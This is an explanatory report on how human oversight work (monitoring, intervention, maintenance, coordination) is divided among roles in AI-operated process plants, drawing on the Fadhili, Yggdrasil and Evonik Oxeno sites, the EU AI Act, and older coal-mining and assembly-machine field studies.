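# How human oversight work is divided among roles in AI-operated industrial systems

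## Oversight work in an automated plant and the ways to divide it

Human oversight of an automated industrial system is the work people do to keep a plant safe and running when software makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions. Refineries, chemical works and power stations have run largely under automatic control for decades. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and controllers compare the readings with target values and adjust valves to reduce any difference. Some companies now also use machine-learning systems to set the targets or adjust the valves. People still watch the process, step in when the automation fails, and maintain the equipment.

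A company can split oversight work among many narrow roles or concentrate it in a few operators. The choice affects the total amount of work, the peak load on any one person, the speed of response and the skills people keep. Most of the evidence comes from automation that predates current AI. Researchers who study AI oversight have only recently begun to describe the overseers' jobs in detail.

### A night shift on a distillation unit

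In this invented but typical example, a refinery's distillation column separates oil into products by boiling point. On a twelve-hour night shift, the console operator watches the column and some neighbouring units on screens in the control room and responds to alarms. The field operator walks the unit, reads local gauges, takes samples and works valves by hand. A mechanical technician and an instrument technician repair what breaks across the whole site. The shift supervisor assigns people, authorises repairs and makes the final decision on a shutdown. A control engineer, who works days, maintains the software.

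Shortly before three in the morning, the valve that returns cooled liquid to the top of the column begins to stick, and the temperature there slowly rises. The control software compensates by cutting the heat at the bottom, so for a while the temperature looks normal and no alarm sounds. The console operator notices that the software is commanding the valve almost fully open but the flow has hardly changed. She switches the valve to manual control and radios the field operator, who finds the stem jammed and regulates the flow through a bypass. The supervisor calls the instrument technician and signs the permit for the repair. Once the technician has freed the valve, the console operator tests it, returns it to automatic control and, at six, describes the fault to the colleague who relieves her. The next day the control engineer adds an alarm for a mismatch between valve position and flow.

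### What oversight burden consists of

Oversight burden is the time, attention and readiness people must supply to keep an automated system safe and running. Repair hours are the easiest part to see but are often a small share of the total.

*Monitoring* means watching the automated system and noticing when it doesn't do what it should. It takes up most of the console operator's night, but very little of it is recorded. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. On the night shift, the information was available throughout as two numbers on a screen, and detection depended on someone comparing them.

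*Intervention* means correcting, overriding or stopping the automated system. Under the same framework, it requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. The console operator had the authority to take the valve out of automatic control, but without a colleague near the bypass, she could have done little more than shut the column down.

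*Maintenance* covers inspection, calibration and repair. Accounts of AI oversight differ on whether it counts as oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, exclude engineering decisions, even when the person overseeing the system also makes them. Gaube and colleagues count retraining or redesigning a system as intervention. The wider definition is more useful for a plant, because a company that hands repairs to its operators changes their whole job, and a definition that excluded maintenance would not cover that change.

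*Coordination* is the work of aligning what people in different roles do. It typically happens through hand-offs, in which a person in one role passes a problem, and what they know about it, to a person in another. Dividing work among more roles creates more hand-offs, each of which takes both people's time and may lose some of that knowledge.

*Readiness* is the work of maintaining skills for rare events through drills, simulator sessions and hands-on practice. Long periods of monitoring weaken people's ability to intervene, so they need more practice as the automation improves. Most of this practice takes place outside shifts, so staffing comparisons that count only people on duty leave it out.

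### Total hours, peak load and speed of response

An analyst can measure the oversight workload as the total across all staff or as the peak load on one person. The two figures often move in opposite directions, and response speed can track either one.

Some arithmetic makes the conflict concrete. Suppose that each of four process units produces 2.4 hours of work demanding action in a twelve-hour shift, in jobs that last ten minutes on average. Utilisation, written *U*, is the share of a person's working time taken up by such tasks. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, and one person deals with them in order of arrival, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait before that person can start on a job:

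average wait = average job length × *U* / (1 − *U*)

The four units need 9.6 hours of active work however they are divided among operators. With one operator for each unit, the company pays for 48 hours, each operator's utilisation is 20%, and a job waits 2.5 minutes on average. With two units per operator, it pays for 24 hours, utilisation is 40%, and the average wait is just under seven minutes. With one operator for all four units, it pays for 12 hours, utilisation is 80%, and the average wait is 40 minutes.

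Real operators handle urgent jobs better than the formula predicts, because they take those first. But they do worse at peak times, because one unit often feeds the next, so faults arrive in clusters and the peaks are higher than they would be if faults occurred at random.

Adding a specialist has the opposite effect. If the console operator briefs a technician for five minutes on every fault, each briefing takes ten person-minutes that a lone operator would not have spent. Her peak load falls because she can then return to her screens. The repair may finish sooner if the technician knows the valve well, or later if he is at the far end of the site. A manager who measures burden by wages and an operator who measures it by the alarms in her busiest fifteen minutes can therefore both be right when they disagree about which arrangement has the "lower burden".

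Studies of the question use a handful of measures, each of which captures a different part of the burden.

- **Workload ratings** record how demanding people found a task. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. A person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the researcher combines the six ratings into one score, with or without weights. The score belongs to one person and one stretch of work. An average over a quiet night can hide ten very bad minutes.
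- **Utilisation** is easy to compute from a log of tasks, but it counts quiet watching as idle time. Nor is a low value always good. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and they regard such oversight as ineffective.
- **Downtime** is the time during which a machine or unit produces nothing. It includes the wait for someone to notice a fault, the wait for someone to come and the repair itself, so it describes the plant's loss and says little about anyone's effort.
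- **Detection time** runs from the start of a fault to the moment someone notices it. A fault that nobody notices has no detection time, so the figure means little without the share of missed faults beside it.

Similar measures appear in proposals for AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. The framework of Gaube and colleagues also came out of that seminar. A working group there suggested judging oversight by the overseers' cognitive load and motivation, the time taken to resolve a problem and the cost to the organisation. The group arrived at these measures through discussion and did not test them or say how to trade one against another.

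### Role breadth and span

Role breadth is the number of kinds of task in one role. Span is the number of machines, process units or reactors that one person oversees. People often fail to distinguish the two when they talk about "concentrating" oversight.

Suppose a plant has four units, four people to oversee them, and four kinds of task: monitoring, intervention, mechanical maintenance and instrument maintenance. The company can divide the work by task, so that one person monitors all four units, another intervenes on all four, and each of the other two does one kind of maintenance on all four. Or it can divide the work by unit, so that each person does all four kinds of task for one unit. As long as the work divides evenly, the number of people multiplied by role breadth (the number of kinds of task each person does) and by span (the number of units each person covers) is sixteen, which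 is the number of task-and-unit pairs to cover.

| Arrangement | People | Role breadth | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| By unit | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two kinds of task each, on all units | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All kinds of task, on two units each | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One person for everything | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With four people and four units, the two divisions fail in different ways. If two units go wrong at once, division by task leaves one person to intervene on both, while division by unit gives two operators one problem each. But under division by unit, nobody watches a unit's screens while its operator is out repairing a pump. Division by unit also requires more training, because each of the four people needs all four skills, which makes sixteen qualifications to keep current instead of four.

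Cutting the staff to two means that either role breadth or span must increase. A company that had divided the work by task can merge pairs of jobs, which doubles role breadth without changing span. If it had divided the work by unit, it can give each operator a second unit, which doubles span without changing breadth. With a single person, both are at their maximum. Managers might describe any of these changes as concentrating oversight among fewer people, but breadth and span can increase separately, so evidence that broad roles work well on one machine does not justify putting one person in charge of four.

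Langer and colleagues describe a large span of oversight in the seminar's autonomous driving case, where one remote person is responsible for all the vehicles in an area without continuously monitoring them. The vehicles escalate critical situations to that person but make time-critical decisions themselves. The working group expected forced task switches, an uneven workload and difficulty in understanding a situation from a distance. It wanted the overseer to receive the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before taking over. It also asked whether the vehicle has a safe state that someone can always impose. The arrangement transfers only partly to process plants, because a car can often pull over, while a distillation column takes hours to shut down in an orderly way and the shutdown has its own hazards.

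### How research on AI describes the overseers

Oversight can be divided by timescale as well as by task and by unit. In work on AI, Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt or correct single outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, they follow the system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. On the distillation unit, the console operator works in the real-time layer and the control engineer, with the new alarm, works in the systemic layer. One person may work in several layers, so the framework fits both narrow and broad roles. For example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report and also flags a pattern of errors works in two layers.

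Its practical part is a template that an organisation fills in for each layer. The personnel heading covers competence, authority, responsibility and intentions. The organisation heading covers the composition of the oversight (one person or a team, one organisation or several), rules, escalation paths and resource limits. A company that is legally required to assign oversight to someone has to settle these questions anyway. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template on an AI system for hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Their remaining cases were air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. None involved a process plant or compared two ways of dividing the same work. The seminar report also lists the choice between centralised and distributed oversight as important but does not settle it.

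Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, defines oversight more narrowly. He treats a person who takes part in every decision as part of the control system, and an overseer as someone outside it who can modify or withdraw control. The console operator would then be part of what the shift supervisor or production manager oversees. This definition is too narrow for plant work because it excludes most monitoring and intervention, but it does show that somebody must also watch the operators' workload and performance. Salgado-Criado also interviewed ten managers in airlines, hotels, banking and retail, who often preferred a group for watching a system's overall behaviour and an individual for scrutinising particular decisions. They also said that speed limits what people can do. An overseer of a slow system can follow a dashboard and adjust settings by hand, while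 a fast system needs automatic alarms and containment first. A plant contains both slow and fast processes. However, the managers were describing systems that set prices and assess loans, where a late correction costs money but seldom injures anyone.

Dividing the work into narrow roles can also separate the qualities that make an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues argue that one person needs causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The console operator knew that the valve had stuck but could not reach it, and the field operator who could reach it learned of the problem only from the radio call. The paper's definition deals with individuals and would need adapting for groups. In a plant with narrow roles, the hand-off has to bring knowledge and power together, which is one reason coordination counts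 as part of the burden. Broad roles can create what the same paper discusses as role conflict, because an operator responsible for both output and safety may hesitate to stop the unit.

For these reasons, researchers have treated oversight as a matter of work design, the psychological study of how tasks, responsibilities and relationships make up a job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues argue that an overseer with a good interface will still do poorly if the job is monotonous or its purpose unclear. They gave twelve people who had marked university work twenty minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 answers, which is less than fifteen seconds an answer. Most participants began by marking everything again themselves, and later judged this inefficient. Some reported feeling bored, tired or useless. Participants found it more engaging to pick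 out borderline and unusual cases.

Faas and colleagues interpret these reactions through SMART, a model on which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. Broadening a role makes the work more stimulating by using a wider variety of skills, but it can also bring overload and conflicting duties. The paper suggests combining oversight with other work where monitoring alone is dull. The workshops did not measure how many marking errors people caught, and participants could take breaks without the risk of equipment overheating. The findings therefore plausibly explain why the mix of tasks in a job matters to the person doing it, but they do not show how broad a plant operator's role should be.

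## Who oversees AI-run process plants

People's jobs at an AI-run plant depend largely on what the AI may do without human approval. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents adjust the process directly. At two Evonik Oxeno chemical sites in Germany and Belgium, a model recommends settings and an operator decides whether to use them. Aker BP's Yggdrasil field in the North Sea, which should start producing in 2027, will rely mainly on conventional automation at first, but two people on land will eventually run all three of its platforms. Most public information about these sites comes from the companies that built or bought the systems, and it covers steam consumption much more thoroughly than staffing.

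### Fadhili: agents that adjust the process themselves

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. An acid gas removal unit washes both out with a solution of amine, a chemical that binds them. Steam then heats the used amine until it releases the gases, and pumps recirculate the amine. Circulating more amine and using more steam produces cleaner gas but costs more, and the best balance changes with the incoming gas and the weather.

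Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese company that supplied the AI, announced that several coordinated agents now control and optimise this unit at Fadhili. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the result and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The announcement does not list the valves or target values that the agents adjust, but the savings it reports suggest that amine flow and steam are among them. According to Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control*, the agents took over areas that operators had run by hand because automating them was difficult.

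An agent that learns by trial and error can't practise on a live gas plant, where a mistake could damage equipment or hurt someone. Yokogawa therefore built a simulator of the plant, where it trained the agents and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit after another, until they controlled the core process.

*Smart control, real impact* (2025), by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, all of Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, describes the usual procedure more fully. The customer supplies two years of process history, from which software generates a simulator. The agent trains in the simulator and can learn stable control of a process such as distillation in about thirty rounds. Engineers then install the finished model on a separate computer at the plant. That computer exchanges data with the distributed control system, the network of controllers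 and screens through which console operators run the process.

The safety functions at Fadhili stayed in the existing control system. The most important are interlocks, which automatically block an action or shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. Yokogawa says it connected the agents to the plant's control system to use these safety functions, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the interlocks remained fully intact. Neither account names a specific interlock. Keeping the interlocks separate from the agents limits the damage an agent can do, but the operator still has to notice slow drifts early enough to correct them gently, because an interlock acts only at the limit and typically stops equipment, which creates a new problem for the control room.

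Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, that the process is steadier, and that operators intervene by hand significantly less often. These are the company's own initial results, published while a detailed evaluation was still in progress. Control's later article, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats the figures and still describes the evaluation as under way. In the announcement, Aramco's engineering services chief, Khalid Al Qahtani, discusses efficiency, sustainability and shareholder value but doesn't mention operators.

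Yokogawa's claim that manual interventions fell matters most for oversight burden. It is plausible, since the agents replaced manual work, but Yokogawa gives no figure for it. Fewer interventions reduce utilisation but don't necessarily reduce monitoring. An operator who once moved a valve twenty times a shift, and now moves it twice, may still have to watch the same screens and the agents as well. Aramco could have given her a second unit, which would increase her span, added maintenance duties, which would increase her role breadth, or changed nothing. Neither company states how many people oversaw the unit before or after the change.

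Donepudi and colleagues make a similar claim about a plant in Japan, where the same algorithm ran a distillation column for the chemical producer ENEOS. In a controlled trial, it operated the column for 35 consecutive days without operator intervention, and steam consumption fell by about 40%. The model resumed work without retraining after a routine shutdown, which is some evidence that it needs little upkeep, though from only one restart. They also write that the system reduced the burden on control-room staff and let them move to "higher-level supervisory tasks". They report no measurement of workload, which would have to include the time spent on those supervisory tasks.

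Executives at both companies describe people as essential, but in general terms and not in reference to the crew at Fadhili. Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value, official says* (2026) reports that Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, Aramco's head of technology, told a conference in Paris that AI systems can increasingly take action under human supervision. In an interview with the Emirates News Agency (WAM) for *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), a Yokogawa executive for the Middle East said that human expertise remains essential to autonomous operation.

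### Yggdrasil: three platforms and a control room on land

The Norwegian oil company Aker BP plans to run all of Yggdrasil from an operations centre in Stavanger. Yggdrasil is about 60 kilometres long and will have three platforms, as well as wells on the seabed. Hugin A will carry the main processing plant, drilling equipment and living quarters. Hugin B, which holds wellheads, will normally have nobody on board, and Munin is an unmanned production platform.

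The largest change is that monitoring and control move onshore. In Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), Yggdrasil's head of operations, Kristian Bay Næss, says that the control room can start, run and safely shut down the whole process plant with no manual work offshore. People on Hugin A will be able to monitor the field, but control will normally stay in Stavanger. Planning also moves onshore. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* describes a small team that will always be in the centre, working beside the control-room technicians to optimise production and keep the equipment available.

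AI has a narrower role here than at Fadhili. Aker BP intends to use AI agents from the first day in planning and in condition-based maintenance, in which technicians service equipment when measurements show wear, not on fixed dates. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, writes in POWER that the AI will give planners and operators anomaly alerts, ranked lists of actions and shift plans. He says that algorithms whose answers vary between runs are a risk in a process plant, and that human operators should keep the final authority. The long-term ambition is a high degree of autonomous operation. At start-up, then, the operators will mostly oversee fixed programs like those in older plants, so evidence from those plants applies fairly directly.

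Hands-on work stays offshore, but much of it becomes periodic. Munin has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck, and crews will visit only for planned campaigns. They will live on a service vessel, the Olympic Notos, and walk across a gangway that compensates for the waves. The vessel will also support campaigns on Hugin B. Hugin A has 42 cabins and will have a permanent crew for the first few years. After that, Aker BP hopes to leave it empty for four weeks out of every six, according to Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), which audited the project in May. DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggdrasil through an advanced digital twin* instead gives four weeks with a crew and two without.

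The difference matters for maintenance. If the platform is empty for four weeks in six, two-thirds of the faults that need a technician occur while nobody is there and wait two weeks on average, so the average wait over all such faults is a little over nine days. If the platform is empty for two weeks in six, the average wait is a little over two days. These figures assume that faults occur at random, that each absence is one unbroken period and that nobody makes a special trip. Urgent faults would justify a trip, but the others would wait for the next crew, and the onshore operators would have to work around them in the meantime.

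Aker BP is trying to reduce that work with reliable equipment and robots. The contractor Aker Solutions reports that operators in Stavanger controlled a robot on another platform, Edvard Grieg, and scheduled inspection rounds in which it took pictures and recorded temperatures and gas readings. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026) describes a 2026 trial on an unmanned platform that also examines how people, technology and work processes fit together. The robots reduce travel to the platforms, but somebody onshore has to direct them and review what they record. That task could fall to the console operators or the support team.

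Moving the controls ashore doesn't by itself reduce the number of people offshore. When Aker BP moved the controls of its Ivar Aasen platform ashore, it said the staff of about 70 would remain as before, according to AOG Digital's *Ivar Aasen Now Operated from Land*. At Yggdrasil, offshore savings depend on simpler platforms and less frequent maintenance.

### What the Norwegian regulator found in the control room

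Havtil's audit is the most informative document on staffing at any of the three sites, and it comes from the regulator rather than the company. Havtil reports that two operators in the central control room will eventually monitor, operate and control the field, and will also handle faults, hazards and accidents. That is a very large span of responsibility for two people. The job combines monitoring and intervention but excludes physical maintenance, which other people do many kilometres away.

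"Two operators" here means two people on duty at a time. Staffing both positions around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year. If an employee works about 1,600 hours a year, the company needs eleven operators, not counting cover for training or illness. The two on duty still have to handle the peak workload themselves.

A 2025 workload analysis at Aker BP found that the planned way of working may be mentally demanding and that operators may face conflicting tasks. The analysts identified high workload in the control room as a risk, even though they assumed that digital tools still in development would work as intended.

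One of those tools is a set of about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for operating wells. After a single command, a sequence carries out a series of steps, such as those needed to start a piece of equipment. Aker BP told the auditors that each sequence should be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. It had tried out individual sequences in a simulator. But operators would have to handle several sequences at once, and Aker BP had neither set criteria for the whole interface under those conditions nor tested it. This is arguably the most important gap the audit found. An operator who can easily follow one sequence may still struggle during the busiest fifteen minutes of a start-up, when a well, a compressor and a separator may all need a decision.

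The support team could absorb some of that peak, but Havtil found no overall assessment of how the team and the control room would work together, and no criteria for when or how the operators should ask the team for help. The two groups sit in an open area with a partition that can be closed but doesn't dampen sound. During the inspection, the auditors could clearly hear conversations from neighbouring work areas, and the company had done no noise analysis. Having the support team nearby may therefore distract the operators as well as help them.

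Havtil recorded four breaches of the regulations. Three concerned the matters above: qualifying the automated sequences, using analysis to support decisions, and involving employees in digital projects. A 2024 review of the control room had barely considered the new digital tools, and Aker BP planned the next review for when the platforms were in operation. By the time of the audit, it had already built the room and settled the staffing. In its English summary, Havtil (2026) asked Aker BP to explain by 31 August how it would deal with the breaches. A separate audit of Munin and its service vessel by Havtil (2026) found six more breaches, one of which concerned plans for ensuring sufficient competence before work begins on the platform.

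None of this shows that two operators are too few. The field isn't producing yet, so nobody has observed a crew running it, and Aker BP has time to correct the faults. Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* summarises the company's second-quarter results for 2026, which put Yggdrasil on course to start in 2027 and said its connection to the Norwegian power grid was complete. Offshore's *Latest North Sea Yggdrasil topsides departs Verdal* reports that Hugin B's topside, the last of the three, has since left the construction yard.

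### Evonik Oxeno: operators who approve each change

Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals with four carbon atoms per molecule, uses a system called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is distilling 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. Plants like this often make the product purer than required so that a change in the feed doesn't spoil it, but this uses more steam.

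According to Evonik, its engineers built the system by first creating a conventional simulation of the physics and chemistry and checking it against real operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A calculation that had taken hours now takes seconds, fast enough to be useful during a shift. The system uses current process data to recommend how to run the plant and displays the recommendation on a dashboard, but the operator makes the final decision.

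The company reports that steam consumption fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8% in the first applications. The steam figure has somewhat better support than Yokogawa's because Evonik researchers also published it in the journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. According to Chemical Processing's summary of the paper, average daily steam use in the 1-butene process fell by 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Other changes at the plant could account for part of this before-and-after difference.

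Under this arrangement the operator's workload may well go up, because she has to read a new screen, judge a recommendation and make an adjustment on top of her existing monitoring. Neither account reports how much effort these tasks take, how many operators there are or how often they reject a recommendation.

The operator's review may also be less effective at catching errors in unusual recommendations. Evonik trained the models on simulated conditions because historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in. An experienced operator can compare an ordinary recommendation with what she has seen work before. For an unusual one she has no such memory, and she may have to either trust the model or ignore it. Her approval does protect against settings that are wrong in a familiar way, or that conflict with something she knows but the model doesn't account for, such as a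 pump due for repair.

The review step may not last. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is developing a way to transfer the model's results to the plant control systems automatically. If the company adopts it for routine changes, the operator's job will be more like the one at Fadhili.

### The division of roles at each site

| | Fadhili | Yggdrasil (planned) | Evonik Oxeno |
|---|---|---|---|
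| What the AI does | Adjusts the process | Supports maintenance and planning | Recommends settings |
| Who monitors the process | Operators, number not stated | Eventually two control-room operators onshore | Operators, number not stated |
| Who checks the AI | Yokogawa before start-up; daily checks not stated | Planners and operators receive its output; no checker named | The operator, for each recommendation |
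| Who intervenes | Operators, less often than before | The same two operators, with a support team nearby | The operator, who also makes the routine adjustments |
| Who maintains equipment | Not stated | Crew on Hugin A; visiting crews on Munin and Hugin B | Not stated |
| Who maintains the models | Not stated; Yokogawa supplied them | Not stated | Not stated; a company team developed them |
| Evidence on workload | Fewer interventions claimed, no figure | 2025 analysis identified high workload as a risk | None reported |

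The row on model maintenance has the fewest entries. Gaube and colleagues would place this work in the slower, systemic layer of oversight. Equipment wears and feeds change, so a model that suited the plant in its first year may not suit it in its third. If the supplier does the retraining, operators have to report their observations to another company, which is harder than radioing a colleague.

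In a broader forecast, the World Economic Forum's *Explore the future of industrial work* projects that machines will lead 64% of tasks in production and 44% in supply chains, while people working with machines will do 67% of tasks in maintenance. The plan for Yggdrasil is similar in that one command may start a compressor, but a person must still travel to repair it. The forecast's percentages count every task equally, however long it takes, so they can't be converted into hours of work or numbers of staff.

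None of the accounts of Fadhili, Yggdrasil or Evonik Oxeno compares one division of roles with another. The three sites also differ in process, location and how much the AI does, so comparing them can't show which division works best.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

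- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the plant's operating company. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before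 putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace.

Whether an industrial AI system is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a safety component, which the Act's 2024 wording defines as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of one. The relevant laws include the rules on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. Annex III also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list chemical production.

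An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

Evonik Oxeno's dashboard probably falls outside the high-risk class, because it only recommends settings that save steam, and an operator reviews them before they are applied to the column. If the settings were transferred automatically, the classification would be harder to decide, because a faulty setting could reach the plant without review. The Saudi plant is outside the EU, but a European gas plant with similar agents would face the same question. Its owner could argue that the agents aren't a safety component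 because independent interlocks would catch a failure before it endangered anyone. If that argument held, keeping the interlocks separate would reduce the company's legal duties as well as the physical risk. Norway isn't an EU member and would apply the Act through the European Economic Area agreement. Aker BP's planning tools would be a borderline case at most. Annex III also covers AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but a shift plan based only on equipment and safety constraints wouldn't qualify.

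Even where the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply, they leave the division of work almost entirely to the company. Article 26 expressly preserves the company's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out oversight. One person could have all the abilities in Article 14, or a team could share them. The Act sets no limit on how many units one overseer may cover and doesn't require a workload analysis. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent for plant crews of the British test for safe staffing or the United States rules on reactor crew size.

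A regulator could still argue from the AI Act's general wording that an operator with four units and a forty-minute queue of jobs is not overseeing a system "effectively", even if the operator has the competence and authority to stop it. The regulator could also argue that "necessary support" might include a second person. Until a court or an authority adopts that reading, ordinary safety law gives regulators stronger grounds to object. Havtil relied on it in objecting to Yggdrasil's control room, citing Norwegian rules that require companies to qualify new technology, analyse health and safety before making decisions, and let employees take part in those decisions. The AI Act's workplace provision requires employers only to inform employees.

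## Field studies of narrow and broad operator roles

No comparison is available from AI-run plants, so the best field evidence on how to divide oversight work comes from older workplaces. In the 1950s, researchers compared single-task groups with multi-skilled teams in British coal mines. Around 1990, a group based at the University of Sheffield studied machine operators who took over handling faults from specialists. Production improved with the broader roles in both settings. The reason it improved matters for an automated plant, because an operator who saves time by not waiting for a technician needs different conditions from one who saves time by preventing the fault.

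### Two ways of organising a coal face

Longwall mining used machinery to extract coal along a single long face. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, described how its introduction broke up the small groups in which miners had organised their own work. The new method ran as a cycle of three shifts, each taking over any work the previous one had left unfinished. The first shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose. On the second, fillers shovelled the coal on to a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

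*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised part of a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On the "conventional" face, each group of men had one main task and its own pay arrangement. On the "composite" face, all the men formed one team, shared pay equally and rotated among tasks and shifts.

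| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38, in 14 groups | 41, in one team |
| Main tasks per worker, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The output figures allow for differences in the thickness of the coal and for the conventional pit's less efficient haulage.

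Much of the lost output came from work that the groups made for one another. The men on the conventional face spent 32% of their time there on activities outside the production cycle, and only 7 percentage points of that were unavoidable. The other 25 points equaled the working time of nine or ten of the 38 men. Fillers, for example, left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and the pullers had to shovel it before they could start their own job. The fillers had little reason to change, because management paid the pullers for the extra work and nobody objected. The composite team spent almost no time on such work.

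The deputies, who were the first-line supervisors, coordinated work on the conventional face. They argued with the groups about what needed doing and bargained over payment for it. The price list had 170 items, compared with seven for the composite team. When the miners coordinated their own work, the deputies could spend more time on safety and on planning for the next few days, and one of the three officials above them became unnecessary. Measuring only the miners' workload would have missed this saving in supervision.

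The two faces differed in pay as well as in role breadth, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Trist and colleagues also compared two adjacent composite faces that had the same pay agreement, the same equipment and equally experienced men. On one face the men had mostly settled into a single main task each, while on the other they kept rotating between tasks. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became much heavier in the last five months, absence rose on the face with fixed jobs but not on the other.

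With pay held constant, the difference in output was far smaller than the 17 points in the table, although the researchers measured it slightly differently. The teams' roles also differed less, because both teams allocated their own work and each shift started the next task as soon as it finished one. Broader roles probably explain some of the 17-point gap, and shared pay and self-management probably explain the rest. The miners also did the production work themselves, whereas a plant operator mostly watches software do it. The finding that applies best to plant operators is that hand-offs between narrow roles create extra work, much of which can fall to supervisors.

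### Assembly machines: from specialist to operator control

By the late 1980s, many factories had computer-programmed machines that could switch between products. Davids and Wall (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology and shopfloor work organisation*, called this programmable automation and argued that its benefits depended critically on how companies organised the work around it. Companies had to decide what the operator should do when a machine went wrong.

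Under *specialist control*, operators run and watch the machine and leave its faults to specialists such as engineers. Under *operator control*, they also deal with most faults themselves. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) tested the two in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, when specialist control was more common. They followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines through a redesign that moved them from specialist to operator control. The machines stood alone, so a fault in one didn't spread along a production line.

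Downtime fell after the change, and it fell most on machines that gave operators more unpredictable problems, which the researchers called high-variance machines. The operators also reported less work pressure and more intrinsic satisfaction, meaning satisfaction with the work itself rather than its pay or conditions.

One likely reason operators feel less pressure under operator control, despite having more duties, is that they can start on a fault at once. Under specialist control, an operator whose machine stops can only report it and wait, while her production target stays the same. If stoppages also become rarer under operator control, she has fewer of them to worry about.

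In a companion theoretical article, *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) distinguished four features of an operator's job: control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production, and contact with other people. They expected these to affect performance, strain and satisfaction in different ways. A broader role can easily increase both control and cognitive demand, and an operator may feel less pressed overall if the added control helps her more than the added thinking tires her. By the same reasoning, operators could feel more pressed if a company made them responsible for faults without giving them the authority, tools or training to deal with those faults.

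How a company measures burden can affect whether a redesign appears to help. These operators reported less pressure, but their utilisation may well have risen, since it counts repairs but not watching. A manager who looked only at a task log could have concluded that the redesign had made the job harder.

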